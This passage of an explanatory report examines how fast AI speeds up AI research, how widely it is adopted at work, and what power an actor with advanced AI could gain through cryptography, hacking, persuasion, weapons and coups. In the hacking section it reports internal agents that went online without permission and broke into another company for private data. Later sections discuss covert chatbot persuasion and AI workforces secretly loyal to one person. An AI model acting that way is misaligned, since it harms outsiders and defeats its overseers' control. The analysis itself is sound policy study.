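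It is also hard to say how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall progress. In one Anthropic survey, staff reported that the company's Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough to double progress. The two estimates differ so much because they imply very different levels of dependence on compute.

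The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

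The figure of two is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But Anthropic's own numbers were similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the public version of a company document said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

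Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The models are meant to test whether it would compound. Without compounding, a tool that doubled everyone's productivity would double the pace of research once, and the pace would then stay at the new level. A one-time jump like this seems to have happened before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress nearly doubled in speed in about April 2024, when companies began to build models that reason at length, and METR could treat the following year and a half as a single steady trend.

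In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and investment in the organisation.

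In an interview that The News International covered in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may be about different things, since a laboratory could release models more often without their measured capabilities rising faster. But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than an internal index, so DeepMind's experience is still a reason to doubt that writing most of the code with AI is enough to set off an acceleration.

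In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated that number. If so, outsiders have probably underestimated how fast software improves, and r may be higher than they estimated. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the view that compute will become the bottleneck.

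The evidence suggests that AI has made AI research considerably faster at Anthropic. It doesn't yet show that the acceleration would continue if the company stopped adding people and chips.

### Faster at what?

METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks whose answers anyone can check, and AI research includes many of these. If an agent changes the training code, it can soon measure whether the model trains faster, and the company can use such results to teach the next model. By contrast, a biologist who changes a drug may have to wait years to learn whether it works.

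Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the self-improvement loop. A laboratory's software progress could accelerate without a similar acceleration in its models' ability to manage a building site.

Whether broad abilities would follow depends largely on data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues, much as Cotra did to Narayanan, that enough simulated practice could let an AI learn each new field from a few real examples. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, replies that much of the necessary knowledge has never been written down, even for AI research. Even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough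 recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail.

Davidson and Reed disagree mostly about timing. Davidson expects AI to get past the shortage of data quickly, while Reed expects many small delays to add several years. During those years, a company could have AI that far surpassed people at programming and mathematics but still learned most other jobs slowly.

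## How fast is AI spreading into work today?

Counting who uses the AI systems already on sale is a first test of the diffusion account. Published figures for AI use in business range from about 25% to almost 90%. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up four measures: how many people use AI at all, how many firms use it, how much of their work they do with it, and how much more they produce as a result.

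### People and their working hours

The most detailed American figures on individuals come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses a national online survey of people aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 60.8% of them used generative AI for some purpose, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work. But workers spent only 5.3% of their working hours using it. In a 40-hour week, that is about two hours averaged over all workers, or roughly five hours for each worker who used it on the job.

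AI saves 2.1% of all working hours, according to the same survey. That works out to about 24 minutes saved per hour of AI use, if people judge their own savings correctly.

The share of workers who use AI has barely moved in the past year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports about 41% for November 2025 from the same survey, and the models improved a great deal over the following nine months. Hours of use have probably grown more than the number of users, since the estimates Narayanan cited from the first years of generative AI were between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

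Anthropic's Economic Index measures tasks instead of hours. Appel and colleagues sorted a million conversations with the company's Claude models and found in August 2025 that 36% concerned computing and mathematics. In 39% of conversations, people handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth, up from 27% about eight months earlier. Where businesses had built Claude into their own software, 77% of use was broadly similar automation. These are shares of Claude's traffic, which a few heavy users could dominate, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the economy's programming AI does.

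### Firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any part of their business in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in four countries.

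| Source | Share using AI | Who is in the sample | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | A representative sample of US employers | Any use in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | US businesses whose payments Ramp can see | A payment for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | Firms of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, according to the executive |
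| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function |

The differences come mostly from the samples. Most American employers are small, so the Census figure largely reflects restaurants, builders and dentists, whereas 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but those firms employed 32% of workers. People also sometimes treat a sample as the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives the Ramp result as a share of "all businesses", although Ramp's data cover only its own customers and miss anyone who uses a free tool.

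Results from even a single survey can be misleading when its question changes. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the share of yes answers rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau started asking about any business function. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that in October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The first result with the new wording was 24.2%, slightly below the last with the old.

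Between those two changes, the Bureau asked the same question for almost a year, long enough to estimate how fast adoption is growing. If AI use follows the S-curve and every firm eventually adopts, a rise from 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks implies a growth constant of about 0.5 a year. At that rate, adoption goes from 10% to 90% in about nine years. That is fast by historical standards, but nobody knows what share of firms will eventually adopt AI, and a firm counts as a user even if a single employee uses a chatbot to draft one email.

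So far firms have also forecast their own AI adoption well, and they have neither expected nor experienced a sudden change. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, about 9% of firms expected in early 2025 to be using AI by midyear, and the actual rate was close to that. A year later, firms expected a rate of 22% within six months, and the Census figure for July was just under that.

### Is this faster than computers and the internet?

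Harvard's tracker estimates that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. The 44% figure is slightly above the tracker's own August figure, so the exact ratio depends on the survey used. Appel and colleagues report that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet around five. Personal computers first reached mass-market buyers in 1981 and took another 20 years to enter most American homes.

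These comparisons with computers and the internet are reasonable evidence of how quickly people start using a tool, but poor evidence of how quickly their work will change. AI spread quickly partly because people already had computers and internet connections, which they had spent decades buying.

The word "use" also covers different things. An employer who bought a computer for a clerk in the 1980s normally expected the clerk to work on it for much of the day, while a person who asks a chatbot one question may count as an AI user. Chatbots also improve without users adopting anything new. Someone who began using one at work in 2023 has a far more capable tool today, but an adoption survey would not measure that improvement. The share of people using AI could therefore stay flat whether what they do with it changes greatly or not at all.

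### Which countries use AI most?

Microsoft publishes a quarterly estimate of the share of working-age people in each country who use generative AI. The world figure for April to June 2026 was 18.8%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Singapore was at 64.3%, and Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%. The United States, where companies built many of the leading models, ranked 21st at 33.0%. Use averaged 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap was widening.

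Microsoft's figure for the United States is little more than half the 60.8% in Harvard's tracker. Microsoft counts people who visit any of about twenty AI websites and apps, so it may miss people who use AI only inside another program. Harvard's tracker relies on survey answers. Either method may be good enough to rank countries or follow a trend, but comparing one country's survey results with another's web traffic is meaningless.

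Ding's theory concerns how many industries reorganise around a technology, which a headcount of chatbot users doesn't measure. The low American ranking therefore doesn't refute his view that the United States is well placed to lead in using AI.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tried to explain the differences between countries from the work people do. They began with estimates of exposure, meaning how much of the time an occupation's tasks take AI could save. A country's exposure is the average over its workers:

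n = Σ(c × e) / Σc

Here c is the number of people in an occupation and e is that occupation's exposure. Suppose 60% of a country's workers have office jobs with an exposure of 0.4 and the other 40% have farm jobs with an exposure of 0.1. The country's exposure is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.28. Among the 141 countries in the study, exposure ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg.

Murugan and colleagues then compared exposure with AI companies' usage figures. In the fitted relationships, a country whose exposure was 0.10 higher had 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person and about 20 percentage points more adoption on Microsoft's measure. Exposure accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81% in OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use, and 61% in Microsoft's measure.

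This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI spreads wherever it is technically useful, because exposure added almost nothing to the prediction once Murugan's group took account of each country's income and share of office workers. Office work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Countries with many office workers also tend to have computers, reliable internet and money for subscriptions, and the study can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of how well AI suits the work. It also has no exposure figure for China.

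### Output and revenue

AI's effect on output is the hardest of the four to measure. The Harvard economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that there are signs of higher productivity from AI, but that they are "debatable and not large". He also estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Both figures measure the effect of extra spending, which doesn't depend on whether anyone finds a use for the data centres.

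*AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quotes Furman as saying in July that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. That is about a quarter of the 2.1% of working hours that AI saves according to the household survey. The two figures could be consistent if workers spend some of the saved time on breaks or unnecessary work. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save.

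Other economists disagree about whether there is any productivity gain to explain yet. American labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to March 2026, well above the rate of the 2010s. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, thinks the "harvest phase" of AI has started. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that also accounts for equipment and for how hard firms work their staff and machines. On that measure, productivity grew by only 0.07% over the same four quarters.

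Industry figures are consistent with what CSIS reported. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that a few industries produced most of the national gain and AI adoption explained little of that gain. In Yotzov's survey, nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

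The AI laboratories' sales have grown rapidly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also describes AI developers' growth as extremely fast, but finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small.

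This is largely because a company's revenue can grow tenfold from a low base and still be a tiny share of national output. The American economy produces about $34 trillion a year, so $100 billion is only 0.3% of it, and some of the AI laboratories' customers are abroad.

Revenue also doesn't measure what the customer gains. Suppose a law firm spends $1 million on AI subscriptions and bills its clients as much as before. The AI company's output rises by $1 million, but the law firm's contribution to GDP falls by the same amount, because national accounts subtract the services it buys from other companies, so GDP doesn't change. Productivity rises only when the lawyers use the tool to do more or better work, or the same work in fewer hours. Many customers may still be on the downward part of the J-curve, paying both for AI and for the people working out how to use it.

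Optimists who expect AI's productivity gains to come later can point to a precedent. Fortune (2026) quotes researchers at the San Francisco Fed who compare today with the mid-1990s, when the internet was spreading and a productivity boom was about to begin. The article also reports that executives perceived larger gains than researchers could find in measures such as company revenue. We would expect this gap shortly before a boom, but also if executives were overestimating how much the tools helped.

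### Is the obstacle the organisation or the AI?

People who accept these figures disagree about why AI hasn't had a larger effect. Some blame friction in organisations, while others think today's models can't do what an ordinary employee does.

Furman thinks friction is slowing AI's spread. In the Yicai interview, he said that most firms have not used AI on any scale, some have hired people to explore it but have no results yet, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. He thinks the economy uses only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity would keep rising even if the models never improved again.

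Furman (2026), *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, uses the example of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which Furman once ran with a staff of about 35. He believes that ten people with current AI could do most of what the council did then. Friends and former colleagues mostly disliked the suggestion. Furman knows the work, but no one has tried running the council with ten people and AI.

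In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that big companies have yet to transform themselves with AI because it is hard to get normal human labour out of a language model, not because their managers are stodgy. A new employee may be of little use at first, but after six months has learned from mistakes, picked up the company's habits and found out what the boss wants. A model starts each session much as it started the last, and users can't coach it as they would a colleague.

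Later that year, in *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope". He argued that companies would adopt a rentable AI as capable as a human worker faster than they hire people, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and every copy would share what one had learned. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. He also pointed out that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. The AI laboratories' revenue is still well under 1% of that.

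Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on Patel's podcast in February 2026. He accepted that the models had gaps but insisted that diffusion delays were real too. Even if a coding tool takes minutes to install, a large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and its managers have to persuade thousands of people to change their habits. Start-ups and individual programmers adopt the same tool months earlier. Amodei described AI capabilities and their spread through the economy as two fast exponentials. The spread lags behind the capabilities and isn't instant, but he said it was faster than for any earlier technology. As evidence he cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years. He also thought models might not need to learn on the job as people do, because they can take in so much material about a task before they start.

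Amodei has a company to promote, and rapid revenue growth could mean either that customers are slowly overcoming friction or that each new model can do a few more things worth paying for. Other figures help a little more in telling these explanations apart.

In Willison's chart of the Census data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 22.1% of those with ten to nineteen and 23.3% of those with one to four. If bureaucracy were the main obstacle, the smallest firms should be well ahead, because they have few committees and no security department. The data therefore counts against a purely organisational explanation, though not decisively. Many tiny firms do manual work that AI can't help with, and a large firm has more departments in which somebody might use it.

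The same lawyers and security staff have to approve an AI tool whether it is for programmers or accountants, yet programmers have adopted AI far more quickly. That suggests the tool's ability matters, as Patel claims, but programmers can also check the output by running it and need less help installing the tool.

The flat share of workers using AI is hard for both sides to explain. Workers can open a chatbot without their company reorganising, so friction should matter less, yet much better models attracted almost no additional users between November 2025 and August 2026. Patel could reply that the new models still couldn't learn a job. That may be right, but it would mean that general improvements in AI are a poor predictor of its spread, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued.

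An AI that can do one task in a job can't necessarily do the whole job, either. Ilian Mihov, an economist also interviewed by Yicai, says AI can now read X-rays and other scans, but hospitals want more radiologists than before because each one can read many more images. Even if AI reads scans perfectly, radiologists still have other work to do, and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more of them.

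If friction is the main obstacle, productivity should rise for years even with today's models as firms learn to use them, and a much better model should change that pace only modestly. Furman expects productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. After a decade, that extra percentage point would make the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise be.

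If Patel is right that the models lack a crucial ability, adoption should stay shallow until a lab supplies it and then accelerate sharply, because companies could then bring in AI much as they bring in a new employee. Amodei's position implies that capability and revenue will both keep growing steeply, with a lag of perhaps a few years between them. The release of a model that improves on the job would be the most informative event. If firms still took a decade to use it widely, Patel would have been wrong about what was holding them back.

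### What adoption figures can test

The present figures are good evidence of how the AI systems people can buy today are coming into use, and they fit the diffusion account fairly well. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) describe adoption among American firms as "widespread but shallow". The same description would have fit the early use of electricity in factories, but AI has become widespread faster, within four years.

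These adoption figures are much weaker evidence about how fast an AI system that could install itself would spread. They all come from a period in which people had to decide what to hand over to AI, connect it to their records and check the results. If an AI could do most of that work, the adoption rates of 2026 would be no better a guide to its spread than those of the dynamo. Forecasters would learn more by tracking whether each generation of models shortens the time between buying an AI system and relying on it.

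These surveys also can't show whether a few users are gaining power. They count people, firms and hours, and then average them. Averaging is the right way to measure how much richer a country has become, but it hides anyone who uses AI far more than everyone else. Anthropic had handed about a quarter of its research and development to AI by August, yet the Census survey would count it as one employer that answered yes, the same as a dentist who had used a chatbot to write a reminder letter.

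## What can an actor do with advanced AI that the rest of society has not adopted?

A laboratory with a much better AI system than anyone else's could use it immediately for some purposes, but others would have to wait until soldiers, officials or factory owners changed how they work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, warns that such systems could give a company abilities once associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons. Both are information work, which depends much less on other people's cooperation than governing a country or building an army does.

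### Mathematics and cryptography

Mathematics requires the least cooperation from the rest of society, because a model needs only computers, published papers and someone to check the proof. In 2026 AI models settled the unit distance conjecture, about points in a plane, and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, but neither result gave anyone power over other people. A theorem gives someone that power mainly when people rely on the mathematics for something else, as they do with cryptography.

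Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which proves who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for an American government standard and had survived two years of expert review. One Anthropic researcher, who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, set the model Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. Several copies of the model read the literature, tried ideas, exchanged messages and found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited.

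The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to attack, but they would have had to be twice as long to give the security HAWK's designers had promised. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

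The attack needed only one person and a model, but profiting from it would also have required victims who used HAWK. Nobody used it yet, so the attack exposed no one's secrets. If banks and ministries had instead spent ten years installing a flawed scheme, an actor who found a practical attack and kept quiet could forge their signatures until somebody else noticed. The banks might then need years to install a replacement, so slow diffusion would prolong the attacker's power.

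Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The model took a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because it runs as a program that either recovers the key or fails. Slow checking delays mathematicians more than it protects the public, because a spy mostly wants attacks that can be tested by running them.

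A secret flaw is also useful only until others find it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier ciphers in a set of test problems, and six to twelve of the full-strength ones. A leader's advantage in cryptography therefore depends on finding flaws that others' models miss.

### Breaking into computers

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI set about 1,200 of the AI agents it used internally to work on tests of hacking skill, in isolation from one another. The agents created a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information.

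OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without the company adopting them or giving consent. The incident is good evidence that an internal system can affect outsiders. It is weaker evidence that such a system gives its owner power, because power means changing the world as one intends, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in.

Chan's group thinks attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cyberspace because AI can speed up both, but it also thinks a state might turn a modest lead there into a decisive one. Defenders could plausibly keep pace with attackers in finding flaws and writing repairs. But Anthropic reports that the people who sort, confirm and fix software bugs already struggle to keep up with the number that models find. Users then have to install each repair, and a small hospital may take months to do so.

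An intruder's gains also vary. A state could steal the design of a jet engine in an hour and still need years to build one. It could shut down a port's computers, but the port's staff might switch to paper, and they would not start taking the intruder's orders. Intrusion gives an actor more power when it can follow up with something else, such as an invasion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems.

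### Persuasion

Persuasion requires the target to take part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind, then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

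AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare, moved them by 8.3 points, and ordinary people moved them by 4.7. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

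The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg's team limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A cleverer model might therefore be only slightly more persuasive, though the experiments did not test this.

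The AI's effect also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later. If an actor used the AI to hold one such conversation with each of 5% of a country's people, average opinion would differ by only about a tenth of a point five to ten months later.

Covert persuasion was less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that secretly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks, it had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of a group of 100 up about one place, and the margin of error included zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly had about ten times the effect. The covert effect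 may have been small partly because people seldom discuss basic income with a chatbot.

To persuade a whole population, an actor needs people to use its AI or platforms to carry its messages, because an unreleased model has no audience of its own. Hackenburg's group notes that a developer whose models everyone uses could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for, but that power depends on wide adoption.

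An actor could use AI to persuade a few powerful people without needing a mass audience, and Chan's group lists this among the ways secret access to AI could threaten institutions. The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of persuasion because they used paid survey participants. A minister deciding whether to sign an order has much more reason to resist, with advisers, a party and a career to consider.

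### Weapons and the armies that use them

A weapon design is of little use until somebody builds the weapon. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, the state would still need factories, production processes and a thousand small policy decisions. It would have to make thousands more decisions before its armed forces could fight with the drones, and the people involved would disagree about many of them.

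Biology is a partial exception. A model can design a protein or a virus, but a laboratory still has to make and test it. Chan's group points out that a virus then spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. A small group with one laboratory might therefore cause enormous harm. Using a disease to gain control would be much harder, since an epidemic could also kill the group's own people.

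Armed forces often have a new weapon without benefiting from it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory. He argues that to benefit, they need both enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it.

His later article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918, but British officers were the world's best at fighting with battleships and at first saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies reorganised around the carrier faster, used it as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare.

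Horowitz argues that an innovation is especially hard to adopt when it threatens an organisation's idea of its main task or the status of its elite, such as an air force's fighter pilots. AI could avoid some of this resistance. A commander can copy a team of AI hackers instead of recruiting and training one, and doing so takes no planes away from pilots. But a navy that wants to replace its destroyers with drones must still overcome opposition from officers who have spent their careers on destroyers.

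The value of an innovation also depends on who else has it. Horowitz notes that machine guns helped attackers when only one side had them, but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War when both sides had them, along with barbed wire. He expected military AI to spread quickly if it came from commercial products, and to give the first adopter a larger advantage if it came from defence research that others could not easily copy. Even a commercial laboratory would be closer to the second case if it kept a self-improving system private.

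In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might give a decisive advantage before anyone deploys them widely. He says they could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with swarms of small drones, or design new biological weapons. Of these, only hacking requires no factory or laboratory.

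Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, after 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. But the coalition's soldiers already had the better weapons and knew how to use them. The war shows how much a lead helps once an army has adopted the technology, but it is a poor guide to what the coalition could have done with only the blueprints.

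### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Those years are a useful test of Horowitz's theory because the country met both of his requirements. It had paid for the bomb, and its airmen already flew bombers that could carry it, so they had to change little about how they fought. As the theory implies, the United States could exploit the weapon, and did so against Japan.

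But the monopoly did not give America control of the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. Horowitz's theory concerns whether armed forces can use an innovation, not whether using it will get a government what it wants. Atomic bombs could destroy Soviet cities, but to rule the country, America would have needed soldiers and officials on the ground and a public willing to support another enormous war.

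An actor's aims and restraint matter as much as its weapon. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen writes that who got the atomic bomb first mattered greatly in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much being second or third mattered in the Cold War. He was responding to the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that American laboratories could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as the United States could not keep one on the bomb.

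The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect comparison for a lead in AI. An advanced AI system might help sabotage a rival's programme or work out which threats would succeed, and the bomb could do neither. But an AI leader today would face rivals that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which no country could do in 1945.

Fearon thinks this greatly limits what the leader could do. North Korea is tiny compared with the United States, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. America's far larger arsenal has not persuaded North Korea to stop developing weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that AI could remove this protection. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

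For most such methods, Fearon describes a countermeasure that needs no advanced AI. A state can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, use decoys and choose its moves at random. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though the persuasion experiments found nothing close to that ability.

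The attacker would also have to succeed the first time, without a realistic test. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37% of the time, and on average one weapon survives. The odds might be better for an attack on a shared command system, which could disable all the weapons together, but the attacker could not safely check this beforehand.

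Rivals may react to an AI system that nobody has used. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. So an actor could become less safe because others overestimated its power.

### Governments that need fewer people

A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd depends on their obedience. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two limits that this dependence places on governments. Security forces can overthrow a government that harms the people they come from, or let others overthrow it. The public can also protest or revolt. AI that did the work of police, intelligence officers and soldiers would weaken both limits, and better surveillance could help a state stop unrest before it grew.

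In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper that Fearon cites, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to coups. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plot. The paper argues that heads of state, military officials or leaders of an AI project could instead create a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. This workforce might control armies of robots and drones, and its loyalty to one person might be hard to detect.

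The main objection is that institutions must first hand tasks over to AI. Officials who use AI to draft letters can still refuse an unlawful order. To prevent such refusals, a government would have to let AI issue the orders and carry them out. An army would have to buy autonomous weapons, connect them to its command system and allow them to fire without a person's approval. Even a tax office, which can have AI examine every return without asking taxpayers to adopt anything, needs its staff to act on the results and the courts to accept them.

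An AI-enabled coup therefore requires extensive use of AI within the state, but not in the rest of society. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, laboratories, governments and armies adopt AI early, so the state could reach that point well before most of society had changed. This would still take time, during which legislators, judges and the officials themselves could object. Slow diffusion thus offers real protection against a coup that it does not offer against a hacker.

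This protection lasts only until a government hands the work to AI, which it might do for ordinary reasons. For example, it could automate its army to save money or keep up with a rival. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes how governments could come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations, giving the systems' developers power that nobody had planned to seize. A coup might then require only changing whom the systems obey. If the systems were secretly loyal to one person from the start, every office that adopted them would add to that person's power.

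The spread of AI to other countries would not solve this problem. If every government had equally good robot police, none would gain an advantage over the others, but each could gain power over its own citizens. No one is known to have carried out a coup this way, so the argument rests on how much rulers have needed other people in the past.

### Factories that build factories

Wealth and military production depend more on the physical world than other sources of power do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to lead to a technology explosion, in which AI systems doing research produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They think an industrial explosion could follow, with robots and automated factories building more robots and factories.

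Their argument for the technology explosion starts from a standard model of research, in which technology eventually improves at a rate of

g = λ × s / β

Here s is the growth rate of the research workforce, and λ (the gain from adding researchers) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) mean the same as in the models of AI research. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ as 0.75 and β as 2.4, so if the research workforce grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

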